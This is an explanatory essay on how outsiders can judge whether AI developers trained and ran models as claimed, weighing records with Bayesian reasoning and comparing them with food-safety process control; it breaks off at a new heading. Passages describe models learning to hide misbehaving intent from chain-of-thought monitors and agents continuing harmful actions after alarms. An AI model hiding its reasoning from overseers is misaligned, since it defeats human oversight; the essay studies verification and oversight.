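# Records as Evidence That an AI System Was Built and Run as Claimed

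## What a record can show about an AI system

AI developers keep records of how they train their models, which safeguards they apply, how the systems behave in use and what staff do when something goes wrong. They publish some of these records, which regulators, customers and researchers use to judge systems they cannot inspect themselves. The systems discussed here learn their behaviour from data and rewards rather than following rules written by a programmer. A "record" is any stored account of what happened, from a signed policy to a machine log. A developer can often produce such an account even if the events in it never took place, so outsiders still have to ask how much a record proves.

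A developer might claim that "no grader read the model's reasoning during training". Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers run monitoring programs over that text to look for signs of bad intent. If the training process also scored the reasoning, a model could learn to leave out the incriminating parts without changing its behavior. OpenAI's guidelines of September 29, 2026 therefore advise that automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. If a developer says it followed this rule throughout a training run, what would justify an outsider in believing it?

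### How developers train and release a model

A training run produces a working model by using data to adjust its weights a very large number of times. The weights are the numbers that determine the model's output for a given input. Microsoft AI (2026) divides the training of its MAI-Thinking-1 model into pre-training, mid-training (with more emphasis on science, mathematics and code) and reinforcement learning. The first two stages give the model knowledge and predictive skill but do not specify how it should behave.

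In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, each attempt receives a score called the reward, and the training software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The grader is the program or model that supplies the score, often a second language model that reads a transcript of the attempt and returns a number. OpenAI also uses "grader" for evaluation graders in testing and monitors in deployment, which complicates the example claim. Developers want monitors to read the model's reasoning, but they don't want programs whose scores feed the reward to read it. A careful version of the claim would cover only those programs.

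The chain of thought is the intermediate text a model produces before its final output. It is useful to overseers because training does not put direct pressure on it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) notes that it may contain information, such as an intent to misbehave, that training explicitly rewards a model for keeping out of its final output.

During a training run, the developer saves checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at particular moments. The released model is derived from one of them. Deployment means putting a model to use. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) distinguishes research in isolated environments, internal deployment to employees, and external deployment to everyone else, with a safety review before each move to the next stage. With a major release, the developer usually publishes a system card, a report on the model's training, tests and safeguards.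 OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is a recent example.

### Why the weights do not settle the question

An outsider with a complete copy of the weights would still not know whether a grader had read the reasoning. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, each adjustment follows this rule:

change in weights = step size × reward × the direction that makes the attempt more probable

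The finished model's weights don't record what the grader read, because the grader affects them only through its score. A grader that saw the reasoning and ignored it would leave the same weights as one that never saw it, given the same random draws. A grader that reacted to the reasoning would leave different weights, but the difference would be spread across billions of numbers, and an outsider has no second, properly trained model to compare them with. Testing the finished model helps somewhat, but quite different training histories can produce the same test results.

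A model's weights hold some evidence of how it was trained. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, use the fact that models temporarily overfit to data they have just trained on, which lets a verifier detect whether a given item was in the training data. But they start from the premise that a trainer needs a protocol to convince anyone else which data produced a set of weights, and the grader's input is harder to recover than the data. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) uses the term "training transcript" for the information that would explain a model's origin, namely the settings of the run, the data, and snapshots of the weights during training. For the example claim, the transcript would also have to include the grader's version, its instructions and the text it received for every attempt. The developer controls all of these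 records, so outsiders have to work from whatever part the developer kept and is willing to show.

### Kinds of record, by distance from the event

A policy is the record furthest from the event, because developers write policies for their models in general and usually before any particular run. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for instance, sets out processes for assessing and reducing severe risks across the models that fall under Californian and European law. In *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) counted at least 12 companies with safety frameworks of this general type and described their contents as measures that developers "intend to implement". A policy against showing reasoning to graders is good evidence that somebody decided on the rule, but an engineer could still have misconfigured the grader afterwards so that it saw the reasoning.

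An attestation, a statement by a person or organisation that something is so, comes a step closer, because it can concern one run and because someone can be blamed for it. OpenAI's September guidelines rely on this accountability. They call for several senior managers to review a safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that the run is safe enough to go ahead), and each manager should be able to veto the run, as reported in IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. Those in charge should answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, agreed in November 2026 to examine OpenAI's models. It may not publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish the finding independently, according to the terms quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. An attestation's value as evidence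 depends on what the signer checked. If a research director signs after just asking the team leader, the attestation shows only what the team leader believes.

Summary reports such as system cards cover a named model and include results, so they record what happened more directly than a general policy does. But staff write them afterwards and choose what to include. The Astra card's section on data and training is three short paragraphs, and much of it describes how OpenAI trains reasoning models in general.

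A raw log is a record that a system writes automatically at the time of the event. For the example claim, the ideal log would hold the exact text sent to the grader for each attempt, along with the score, the grader's version and the checkpoint that made the attempt. An outsider could then search the grader's inputs for reasoning text without relying on anyone's word. Real logs can fall short of this in ways that are easy to miss. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, citing TechCrunch, reports that Apollo will see code, datasets, and reinforcement learning results "with available reasoning traces and rewards". A reasoning trace stored beside a reward shows that the model wrote the reasoning and that something scored the attempt, but not what the grader received. To establish that, an examiner would have to read the code that assembled the grader's input and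 confirm that it was the version in use.

Re-running the computation gives the most direct evidence. A verifier takes a saved checkpoint, applies the recorded data and settings in the recorded order, and checks whether the result matches the next checkpoint the developer claims. The verifier observes a match first-hand, whereas every other kind of record is someone else's account. But re-running every step is expensive because it "just reproduces the training process", as *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) puts it. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* calls a full re-run unworkable, partly because developers would be unlikely to reveal their data, weights and settings.

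### Three claims and four tests

Developers tend to present three claims together, though each needs different evidence. The first is that they built the model as stated, using the data, rewards and graders they describe. The example claim is of this kind. The second is that they run the model as stated, with the controls they describe switched on. For instance, OpenAI writes in the Astra card that it has added monitoring for misaligned behaviour to all external use in which the model operates tools. Even a perfect training log would not help check this, because the evidence is in the deployment systems. The third claim is that the model is safe, meaning that it will not do unacceptable harm in the ways people use it.

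*Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2019) divides the life of a learned system into data management, model learning, model verification and model deployment, and treats assurance as the production of evidence at every stage. A safety claim therefore has to draw on evidence from all four stages, and it can fail even when the records behind the other two claims are in order. OpenAI reported such a failure in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026). During limited internal use, a model built for long tasks showed failures that the existing pre-deployment evaluations had not captured, and the company paused access. Even an accurate record of those evaluations would not have shown these failures.

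Four tests apply to a record, whatever claim it supports. One is fidelity, which means that the record matches what happened. A record can fail this test without anyone being dishonest. On September 22, 2026, OpenAI revised Astra's published scores on HealthBench, one of the evaluations in the card, because it had misconfigured the earlier runs. The original scores may have accurately recorded the output of those faulty runs. Similarly, a log that stores an exact copy of a grader's settings file, but not the text the grader received, can mislead readers about what happened.

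A record is complete if it contains everything it ought to. Gaps are especially damaging to the example claim because it begins with "no". Millions of accurate entries cannot support it if the logging left out one cluster of machines or one late stage of the run. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* describes a similar gap in proofs about training data, in which a developer could train on a private dataset first, then on the approved one, and offer proof of only the second part. A log may give its reader no sign that entries are missing. By contrast, Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, part of an index that scores developers on what they disclose, marks items about training data "Not disclosed".

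A record is bound to a model if it demonstrably concerns the model now in use. Names are a poor guide to this because one product name can cover several sets of weights. OpenAI cautions in the Astra card, for example, that the comparison scores for its earlier models may come from later versions of those models and may differ from the values it published at launch. If a developer holds a clean grader log for one run and then trains the model further before release, the log covers only part of the released model's history.

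A record is relevant if the facts in it bear on the safety claim. Even if a log is faithful, complete and bound to the right model, and no grader read the model's reasoning, that reasoning may still be an unreliable guide to what the model will do. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* describes two other ways reasoning can become unreliable. Developers sometimes train new models on the outputs of older ones, which can pass on bad habits of reasoning, and rewards for final answers can also affect the text that precedes them. The reviewer thinks it plausible that either matters more than a small amount of accidental grading. The log could therefore show accurately how the developer graded the run, yet have little relevance as evidence of safety.

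### How much a record should change belief

Bayes' rule gives a way to put a figure on this. In its odds form it reads:

odds after seeing the record = odds before × P(record, if the claim is true) / P(record, if the claim is false)

The fraction is the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the record is if the claim is true than if it is false. A ratio of 1 means the record does not change how probable the claim is.

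Suppose an outsider starts out 80% confident, or at odds of 4 to 1, that no grader read the reasoning. The developer produces a written policy and a signed statement, which 95% of compliant developers and 90% of noncompliant ones could produce. The likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06, which raises the odds to 4.2 to 1 and confidence to about 81%. Suppose instead that the developer produces a full log of grader inputs, tied to the released model, which 95% of compliant developers but only 10% of noncompliant ones could supply. The ratio is then 9.5, which raises the odds to 38 to 1 and confidence to about 97%.

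The same figures also determine what the outsider should conclude if the developer doesn't produce a requested record. The ratio for a missing record comes from the remaining percentages: 5% against 10% for the policy and statement, and 5% against 90% for the log.

| What the outsider receives | Likelihood ratio | Confidence, starting from 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Policy and signed statement | 1.06 | about 81% |
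| No policy or statement | 0.50 | about 67% |
| Log of grader inputs | 9.5 | about 97% |
| No log of grader inputs | 0.06 | about 18% |

All of these numbers are illustrative; nobody has measured such rates for AI developers. Producing the easy document raises confidence in the developer by one percentage point, while failing to produce it lowers confidence by thirteen. A missing log lowers confidence much further, to 18%, but only if nearly every compliant developer keeps such a log and would hand it over. If only 30% of compliant developers and 3% of the others could supply one, a log would still raise confidence to about 98%, but its absence would lower it only to about 74%. A missing record is therefore strong evidence against a developer only where good record-keeping is normal and trade secrecy is not a ready excuse.

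A record's value as evidence depends mostly on the bottom of the fraction, the chance that a developer could produce the record even if the claim is false. A developer can make a false claim in good faith. Redwood Research recounts that at both OpenAI and Anthropic, graders have read reasoning by accident, and a manager who doesn't know about such an error will sign the statement honestly. Honesty alone therefore does little to lower that chance from 90%. To lower it, the record must be one that would have looked different if the error had occurred.

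Adding more documents does not help much, because likelihood ratios multiply only when the records are independent of one another, given whether the claim is true. If a signed statement and a system card both rest on what one team leader believed, the second adds almost nothing to the first.

An outsider also has to decide how to treat evidence that a developer mentions but does not share. Redwood Research's reviewer distinguishes three attitudes: assume that the missing details support the developer, go only by what is available, or assume that the developer picked its evidence in order to persuade. The third attitude pushes the likelihood ratio towards 1, because a developer that selects its evidence would have found something favourable to publish whether or not its claim was true. The reviewer found OpenAI's account of its own error very reasonable under the first attitude, a bit worse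 under the second and "absolutely not convincing" under the third. The likelihood ratio therefore depends on both the record and how the reader thinks the developer came to release it, so people who disagree about the developer will weigh the same record differently.

There are four competing views on which records are strong evidence. The first is that developers should control and measure the critical steps of production, as food manufacturers do under Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points. Critics of that approach hold the second view, and expect organisations to perfect their paperwork without changing their practice. The third view favours records that the computation itself produces and that nobody can alter undetected. The fourth relies on outside examiners who can question staff and check the original records. Proponents of these views disagree about whether training records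 match what developers ran, whether deployment logs are complete and read in time, whether a controlled process yields a safe model, and what would make a developer record unwelcome facts truthfully.

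## The case for process control, as in food safety

Under Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points (HACCP), a food manufacturer identifies the production steps that determine whether the food is safe, sets a measurable limit at each one, and records whether production stayed within it. Someone who wants AI developers to work the same way would argue that good records of this kind are better evidence than tests of the finished product, because a fault too rare to show up in any affordable test can still hurt many people once the product reaches millions.

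### From space food to regulation

HACCP began in the early 1960s, when NASA needed food that would not make astronauts ill on the way to the Moon. Dowdy's *From Mercury to the ISS* describes it as joint work by Paul Lachance of NASA, Howard Bauman of the food company Pillsbury and Mary Klicka of the US Army's laboratories. According to NASA's *How the Moon Landing Led to Safer Food for Everyone*, the team at first relied on thorough testing of finished food and destroyed batch after batch when it found irregularities. Testing also destroys the food tested, so doing enough of it to be nearly certain the food was safe would have left little for the astronauts to eat.

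From 1963 the Apollo program gave all its contractors reliability guidelines based partly on Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA), a military method in which engineers list the ways each part of a system can fail and the effects of each failure. NASA intended the guidelines for spacecraft hardware, but it also considered food critical to the mission. Lachance and Bauman therefore identified the points in production where a hazard could enter the food, worked out how to control it at each one, and took frequent measurements there. NASA also required them to keep meticulous records.

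According to Open Casebook's *Prevention, Inspection, and Risk*, Pillsbury brought the method into its ordinary business after safety problems with its baby food, and presented it to the industry in 1971. That summer two people died of botulism from canned soup, and in 1973 makers of low-acid canned food became the first to face HACCP rules. The rules didn't cover most other producers for another twenty years. In 1993 hamburgers from the Jack in the Box chain killed four people and sickened more than 500, according to the Economic Research Service of the US Department of Agriculture (USDA). The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) adopted HACCP for seafood in 1995, and the USDA issued its rule for meat and poultry in 1996.

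Before the new rules, plants did not have to keep safety records, so inspectors saw only the conditions on the day they visited. Jenny Scott of the FDA told NASA that inspectors "still poke and sniff", but that records give a better picture of whether a plant is consistently in control. An outsider who tests a finished AI model is in much the same position as an inspector without records, able to see the model clearly at the time of the test but not what happened in the months before.

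### The seven principles on a cooked-poultry line

The international version of HACCP comes from Codex Alimentarius, the food standards body of the United Nations' food and health agencies. Its *General Principles of Food Hygiene* (2022) sets out seven principles. They apply, for example, to a plant that cooks chicken pieces in a continuous oven and sells them ready to eat.

The plant first carries out a hazard analysis. Its team draws a diagram of every step from raw chicken to sealed pack, including any reworking, then walks the line during all hours of operation to check the diagram. The team lists what could go wrong at each step and picks out the significant hazards, which are those likely to reach an unacceptable level unless controlled, such as *Salmonella* on the raw chicken.

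Next, the team chooses the critical control points, the steps at which a control is essential. The oven is the obvious one here, because no later step would kill the bacteria. Clean floors matter too, but under Codex, ordinary cleanliness should be in place before a HACCP plan starts.

The third principle calls for a critical limit, a measurable value that separates acceptable from unacceptable food. The USDA's Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS) has determined that an internal temperature of 165 °F achieves at least a "7-log reduction" of *Salmonella*, according to its *Information on Validation of Labeled Cooking Instructions*. A 7-log reduction divides the number of live bacteria by ten million. If a piece of chicken has 10,000 bacteria before cooking, the expected number of survivors is 0.001, or one bacterium for every thousand such pieces.

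The plant must then monitor whether the limit is being met. Staff might measure the centre of the thickest pieces every ten minutes. If a reading is 158 °F, the fifth principle requires a corrective action that the plant has planned in advance. Under Codex's definition, staff have to bring the oven back under control, set aside the affected chicken and decide what to do with it. If they take a reading every ten minutes, they only have to hold back what the oven produced since the last good reading.

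Under the sixth principle, the plant validates its plan and then keeps verifying that the system works. For example, a technician checks the thermometers against a reference instrument, and a supervisor compares the temperature log with the production schedule to look for gaps. The seventh principle requires records of all this. An entry might read "14:10, batch 231, probe 3, 158 °F, line stopped, 400 kg recooked". Under the Codex guidelines, someone should review such records before the product leaves the plant.

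That entry is useful to an outsider partly because it is unflattering. It gives a specific failure and a quantity of chicken, and an inspector could compare both with the plant's maintenance and stock records. An inspector could not do the same with a signed statement that the plant cooks its chicken properly.

### Why tests of the finished product miss rare faults

Suppose an oven fault leaves 0.1% of packs contaminated, and a laboratory tests 60 packs at random with a test that never errs. Writing p for the share of contaminated packs and n for the number tested, the chance that the laboratory finds nothing is:

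P(no contaminated pack found) = (1 − p)^n = 0.999^60 ≈ 0.94

So about 94 times in 100, the plant would ship the batch with a clean laboratory report. The laboratory would have to open about 3,000 packs to have a 95% chance of finding even one contaminated pack. A run of 100,000 packs would contain about 100 contaminated ones.

The same formula applies to a model that does something dangerous once in a million prompts. If a developer tests it on 10,000 prompts drawn at random from ordinary use, the chance of seeing the behaviour is 1 − 0.999999^10,000, or about 1%. A 95% chance would take about three million prompts. If users send 100 million prompts a day, the behaviour will turn up about 100 times a day. If all 10,000 test results were clean, the developer could rule out, at 95% confidence, only rates above roughly 3 in 10,000, which is 300 times the true rate in this example.

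AI developers have some advantages over food laboratories. Testing a model doesn't use it up, and three million automated prompts may be affordable if software can score the answers. Testers can also choose prompts they expect to trigger a fault, which gives them a better chance of finding one than the formula for random sampling suggests. These advantages shrink when nobody has thought of the fault, or when it appears only in tasks that last for hours and cost too much to repeat thousands of times.

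Measuring the oven's temperature avoids the sampling problem because the cause of the contamination isn't rare, unlike the contaminated packs. If the oven runs cold for an hour and contaminates only one pack in a thousand, every accurate reading in that hour will still be low, so a single reading is enough to stop the line.

*The Importance of Hazard Analysis by Critical Control Point* (Wierup, 2023) describes a Swedish mill whose feed infected 80 of the 197 broiler flocks it supplied with *Salmonella* between December 1981 and June 1982. The mill tested more during those seven months, particularly finished feed, but the tests kept coming back negative. Staff finally found the bacteria inside the production line. Even very small numbers of *Salmonella* can infect a young chick, and Wierup concludes that testing large volumes of finished feed is not an effective control in practice.

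When the industry later adopted HACCP, it took samples from five points along the line every week. One sample was material from the intake, and the other four were dust from the air filters, the pellet cooler room, the tops of the coolers and the top of the finished-feed bin. Dust presumably collects traces from a lot of feed, so a sample of it can reveal contamination that a handful of pellets would miss.

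### Validation and verification

For the oven records to show that the chicken is safe, the temperature limit must be high enough to kill *Salmonella*, and the chicken must have reached it. Codex Alimentarius defines validation as obtaining evidence that a control, properly carried out, can deal with the hazard. Verification means checking whether the control has been operating as intended. The plant validates the 165 °F limit with laboratory evidence about bacteria, and it verifies the cooking with calibrated thermometers and complete logs.

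Setting a safety limit does not ensure that it is met. Washington State already required hamburgers to be cooked to 155 °F before the 1993 Jack in the Box outbreak. The USDA Economic Research Service reports that the investigation suggested the chain's employees had cooked them below that temperature, and in some instances below the 140 °F that the FDA recommended. Regular temperature readings at the grill would have shown the problem at once.

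The opposite failure is harder to see from a plant's own records. FSIS had published cooking times and temperatures for beef, and some plants used them for poultry. FSIS's *Time-Temperature Tables for Cooking Ready-to-Eat Poultry Products* warned that these plants could be undercooking, with a greater risk where the raw meat carried a lot of *Salmonella*. Such a plant could have accurate thermometers and a complete log, signed by a supervisor on every page, which truthfully showed that each batch of poultry met the limit for beef.

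Suppose the logs leave an inspector 98% sure that the plant met its limit, but the laboratory evidence leaves her only 60% sure that the limit controls the hazard. If the two doubts are independent, she can be about 59% sure that the process made the food safe. Perfect logs would raise that only to 60%. Of the four tests for records, verification supports fidelity and validation supports relevance, and a developer can't make up for too little of one with more of the other. Codex added the need for validation to its principles in 2020, and Food Safety Magazine notes that the third principle now includes the phrase "validated critical limits".

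### What mandatory HACCP achieved

The 1996 US rule for meat and poultry is the most closely studied test of the method. USDA phased it in between 1997 and 2000, starting with the largest plants. The rule combined HACCP plans with compulsory *Salmonella* testing and a limit on positive results, so studies cannot easily separate the effect of process control from that of the tests. For broilers, the limit was 20%, which in practice meant no more than 12 positive carcasses in a set of 51. The government used these tests to judge a plant's process over time, which takes far fewer samples than clearing each batch.

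USDA compared samples taken before and after the rule came in and found that the share with *Salmonella* fell from 8.7% to 6.5% on pig carcasses, from 7.5% to 4.8% in ground beef and from 49.9% to 36.4% in ground turkey. Of the 114 plants with complete data across these products and broilers, 100 met their standard. The comparison had no control group of plants outside the rule, so the figures also include the effect of anything else that changed in the industry at the time.

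The best-known estimate for illness comes from Michael Williams and Eric Ebel, who worked at FSIS, the agency that wrote the rule. They estimated that the rule prevented about 190,000 *Salmonella* illnesses from chicken. In their model, the proportion of contaminated broiler carcasses fell by 56% between 1995 and 2000 and by 13% from 2000 to 2007, according to the NCC Washington Report (2012), a chicken industry newsletter. The 190,000 is a modelled figure based on health surveillance and surveys of slaughter plants. Ollinger and Bovay (2015) accept the early gain but see no evidence of further improvement since 2000.

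Hospital records are less encouraging. Chui, Webb and colleagues (2009), in *Geographic variations and temporal trends of Salmonella-associated hospitalization in the U.S. elderly*, expected admissions to fall faster once HACCP began. They found 27,790 *Salmonella* admissions among about 200 million Medicare records from 1991 to 2004, and fitted a trend line that could change slope at the start of 1997:

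log(expected weekly rate) = a + b₁ × (weeks before 1997) + b₂ × (weeks after 1997) + seasonal terms

Across the contiguous United States, the slope was −0.0009 both before and after the rule, a decline of about 4.6% a year (p = 0.92 for a difference). The decline sped up in the Pacific states and stopped in Kentucky, Tennessee, Alabama and Mississippi. The researchers had no region without HACCP to compare against, and they point out that admissions might have been higher still without the rule. They also counted *Salmonella* from every source, including foods the rule did not cover.

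WATTAgNet, a poultry trade publication, likewise saw no obvious change in reported human cases and no correlation between those cases and the contamination found on chicken. FSIS responded, according to WATTAgNet's *Will tougher Salmonella standards for poultry reduce human illness*, that a rise in illness from one food can hide a fall from another. Health agencies also became better at finding outbreaks over the same years, which makes the trend harder to interpret. *History, development, and current status of food safety systems worldwide* cites an often-repeated estimate that HACCP had cut American foodborne illness by 20% by 2003. That estimate deserves little weight because it is hard to reconcile with an unchanged national trend in hospital admissions.

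The Swedish feed data are stronger evidence because Sweden also tested the flocks before slaughter. Its feed industry introduced HACCP monitoring in 1991. Over the next 15 years, the mills increased their sampling from about 4,400 to 10,000 samples a year, and the share containing *Salmonella* fell from 2.0% to 0.3%. The number of infected broiler flocks fell from about 40 a year to fewer than five. It has generally stayed low since, even though production has grown from 39 million chickens a year to 112 million. The flocks would not have improved if the mills had only become better at producing clean test results.

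Other changes make it harder to attribute the decline to HACCP. In 1984 Sweden made flock testing compulsory and stopped compensating farmers for infected flocks, which gave everyone a reason to prevent them. But Wierup reports little change in infections over the following four years. The decline began in 1988, when mills were gradually adopting HACCP-style monitoring. Nobody has comparable figures for contamination inside the mills before HACCP, and there was no control group.

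A later outbreak shows how much depends on acting on the measurements. In 2004 and 2005, feed from two mills with HACCP monitoring infected 78 pig herds. The mills' owner had switched to imported soymeal from crushing plants with a poor or unknown *Salmonella* history. The company's mills made about 75% of the country's feed and accounted for 87% of the contaminated samples, so the monitoring had detected the problem. Wierup attributes the outbreak to heavily contaminated ingredients and poor management of the HACCP procedure. He stresses that the gains elsewhere required mills to intervene whenever they found *Salmonella*.

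Together, these studies are good evidence that process control can reduce a known contaminant, but only weak evidence that the US rule made people healthier. The companies studied were also under inspection and had money at stake. The UK Food Standards Agency's *Food safety and HACCP* lists "evidence of due diligence" among the method's advantages. This advantage gives a business a reason to keep records whether or not they are accurate, and some food plants have passed audits and then caused outbreaks.

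### Control points for a language model

AI developers already organise some of their controls by stage. Microsoft groups the controls in its AI risk assessment framework under headings such as data processing, model training, model deployment, system monitoring and incident management. HACCP would go further by requiring developers to identify the few critical steps, set the measurement that separates a pass from a failure at each one, and name who has to stop work when a step fails.

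Writing on HACCP and language models tends to cover how the models can help food companies, as in *Enhancing Food Safety in Supply Chains* (2024). The table below applies HACCP to the models themselves. It is an illustration with invented numbers, not any developer's actual plan. A "fingerprint" here is a short code that software computes from a file and that changes if the file changes. An agent is a model that can act through tools, for example by running programs or sending messages.

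| | Data intake | Reward code | Release | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Questions from a safety test get into the training data, so the model passes by recalling them | A grader reads the chain of thought, and the model learns to hide its intentions | Users get a version that nobody evaluated | An agent continues a harmful action after an alarm |
| Critical limit | No 20-word match between a training batch and the test questions | No reasoning text in the input of any grader that affects rewards | Weights, instructions and safeguard settings all match the evaluated version | Staff cut off access within 15 minutes of a severe alarm |
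| Monitoring | Software searches every batch before training | Software checks every grader input before scoring | Software compares fingerprints at every launch and update | The alarm system times every response |
| Corrective action | Remove the text; if the model has already seen it, replace the test | Stop the run, fix the code and return to the last clean checkpoint | Block the release or restore the evaluated version | Cut off access, suspend similar agents and find the cause of the delay |
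| Verification | Staff plant known questions and see whether the search finds them | Staff insert marked reasoning and see whether the check blocks it | A second team recomputes the fingerprints from the live servers | Managers hold unannounced drills |
| Record | Batch, search version and matches | Exact grader input, grader version and checkpoint | Both fingerprints, the time and the evaluation report | Times of alarm and cut-off, and who acted |

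The method is most useful for the reward code. Suppose a training run has ten million attempts, and one badly configured task sends the model's reasoning to the grader in 0.1% of them, or 10,000. An engineer who reads 60 random grader inputs after the run has a 94% chance of missing the problem, as the food laboratory did. Testing the finished model is even less likely to reveal the problem, because the weights do not record what the grader received. A program that checks every input before scoring it would catch the first of the 10,000, provided it can recognise reasoning text. The verification step tests whether it can. Unlike laboratory testing, the check does not destroy what it examines, so the developer can run it on every input.

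The control at release instead ties the evaluation to the version people are using. Matching fingerprints show that this version is the one that was evaluated, but they don't show that it is safe.

The data column contains the same kind of mistake as the beef tables. A search for 20-word matches will miss a test question that someone has reworded or translated. A developer could therefore meet the limit on every batch, keep flawless records, and still train the model on test questions. Validating the limit would require planting reworded questions in training data and measuring how much they raise the model's scores. The 15-minute limit in the last column would need similar validation, such as trials of how much damage an agent can do in that time. The table does not show whether any limit for AI has support comparable to the laboratory evidence behind 165 °F.

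### Hazard methods already adapted to AI

Two other methods from safety engineering do have published versions for AI. One is FMEA, which inspired HACCP. *Introducing The ML FMEA* (Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues) adapts it to machine learning, with examples from self-driving vehicles. The paper divides development into eleven steps, from requests for data through training and deployment to feedback on the model in use. For each step, it lists what could go wrong and what might prevent it. For example, if data collection takes too long, a vehicle may learn from scenes recorded in the wrong season, so the paper suggests that requests specify the season and time of day.

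The team then ranks the possible failures by a risk priority number:

risk priority number = severity × occurrence × detection

In FMEA, engineers commonly score severity, occurrence and detection from 1 to 10, with a higher detection score for a failure that is harder to notice, and multiply the three. A grader that reads the chain of thought might score 8 for severity, 3 for occurrence and 9 for detection, for a product of 216. An automatic check on the grader's inputs could lower the detection score to 2 and the product to 48. The scores are judgments, so the product is useful mainly for deciding what to fix first. A team could complete an FMEA without setting any limit at which work must stop, and much of the advice, such as to collect diverse and representative data, doesn't include a figure. FMEA is therefore a good way to find candidates for critical control points, but someone still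 has to set and validate the limits.

Schmitt and colleagues observe that machine learning experts already know most of these remedies but tend to apply them when a model performs badly, rather than working through the whole process in advance. With a completed table of failures, an outside reviewer can challenge something specific, such as an omitted failure or a detection score that looks optimistic.

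*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) describes the four stages of Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). Analysts first identify the losses people want to avoid and the hazardous conditions that could lead to them. They then map who or what controls each process, whether a manager, a team or a program, and what information each controller gets back. Next, they examine how each control action could be unsafe. Finally, they trace how each unsafe action could come about.

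The third stage uses a fixed set of questions. For example, when staff need to switch on a safeguard for a new model, they might never do it, or they might switch on one designed for a weaker model. They might do it after the release instead of before, or switch it off again too soon. Any of these errors could leave the deployed model with safeguards that do not match its actual capabilities or autonomy, which is one of the eight hazards listed in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026).

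STPA can find failures that a table of control points would miss. Suppose a developer releases exactly the weights and settings it evaluated, and a product team later connects the model to a company's email and payment systems. The fingerprints still match and every limit in the table is still met, but the model can now do far more damage than anyone tested for. An STPA analyst would find this gap by asking whether the people responsible for safeguards are told about new connections. Dobbe (2022) argues more generally in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* that technical choices about the model cannot make a system safe by themselves, so the analysis has to cover the system's users, its setting and the institutions around it. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) also argues for hazard analysis centred on processes.

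Evidence that STPA works on AI is thin. Mylius cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months to analyse the reliability of a service. They found defects that, if known earlier, would probably have let Google prevent at least four major incidents. This estimate was made in hindsight and concerns the reliability of ordinary software. Mylius also found that the safety frameworks of frontier AI companies mentioned workshops, expert discussions and forecasting but described no systematic way of identifying hazards. If that is right, an outsider reading a developer's records cannot tell whether a hazard is missing because the developer ruled it out or because nobody at the workshop raised it.

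Process control also leaves room for testing, as long as the tests come early enough for the team to act on the results. In *Data-Centric Governance*, McGregor and Hostetler (2023) call for "continuous assurance", which means continuously verifying and validating that a system meets its requirements. They borrow the idea from software engineering, where teams run automatic tests after every change to the code. An AI team would turn a requirement such as fairness into a dataset and a score, and run the evaluation throughout development and after release. They argue that if a team tests only at the end and the system fails, it must either wait months for a new version or release the faulty one.

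McGregor and Hostetler add two conditions that a food inspector would recognise. The people who build the model should not see the evaluation data, because even comparing scores across several versions can lead them to fit the model to the test. Someone also has to keep the data up to date as the world changes, just as a food plant recalibrates its thermometers. The paper uses two invented companies, one careful and one careless, to explain how continuous assurance should work, so it doesn't measure whether the method works in practice.

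## The case that records become paperwork

Sceptics of process control can accept that a well-run oven makes safer chicken. But they argue that once customers and regulators judge a plant by its records, managers have a reason to improve the records rather than the plant, because that usually costs less. The records then become a less accurate account of how the plant is run. The sceptics expect the same to happen with AI developers, and cite food plants, a military aircraft and carmakers as precedents.

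### How paperwork drifts from practice

Suppose a large customer buys only from AI developers that review every model for safety before release. The customer can see that a review procedure exists and that somebody signed the form for each model, but not how carefully the reviewer checked it. A thorough review takes a team three weeks and may delay the launch, while a quick one takes an afternoon and produces the same signed form, so either wins the contract. When a deadline is close, the team does the quick review. If nothing goes wrong, it does so again, and after a few releases the quick review becomes normal, even if nobody lies.

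In 1977, the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations adopt formal procedures partly because outsiders expect them, and that having the procedures earns an organisation legitimacy whether or not they help with the work. Where a procedure would get in the way, the organisation keeps it on paper and lets staff work as before. Meyer and Rowan called this separation "decoupling". It can last for years because people inside and outside the organisation assume good faith and don't look closely. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) draw on Meyer and Rowan's work to warn that making procedures more rigid can widen the gap between policy and practice.

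In *The Audit Society*, the accounting scholar Michael Power argued that auditors tend to examine an organisation's own system of controls rather than the work itself, which would take longer and require more expertise to examine. Organisations respond by building systems that are easy to audit. At worst, the audits become what Power called "expensive but meaningless rituals".

Lauren Edelman studied how American employers responded to civil rights laws that banned discrimination without spelling out what compliance required. Many responded with symbolic compliance, setting up equal-opportunity offices and grievance procedures that signalled they took the law seriously but did not necessarily change how they treated their staff. Edelman and her colleagues also argued that courts came to accept such structures as evidence of compliance, so employers had helped set the standard that judges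 applied to them. An AI law that demands "adequate" safeguards without defining them would give developers the same opportunity.

HACCP plans can end up as paperwork too. Nyarugwe and Gough (2026), in *From Compliance to Capability*, describe plants where the plan passes every audit but sits in a large binder that few people have read in full. The team holds its annual review and records who attended. On the factory floor, workers under time pressure take shortcuts and delay reporting problems, while managers believe they have a full view of the risks. Nyarugwe and Gough write partly from experience with clients, so their account illustrates the problem but doesn't establish how common it is.

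### Peanut Corporation of America

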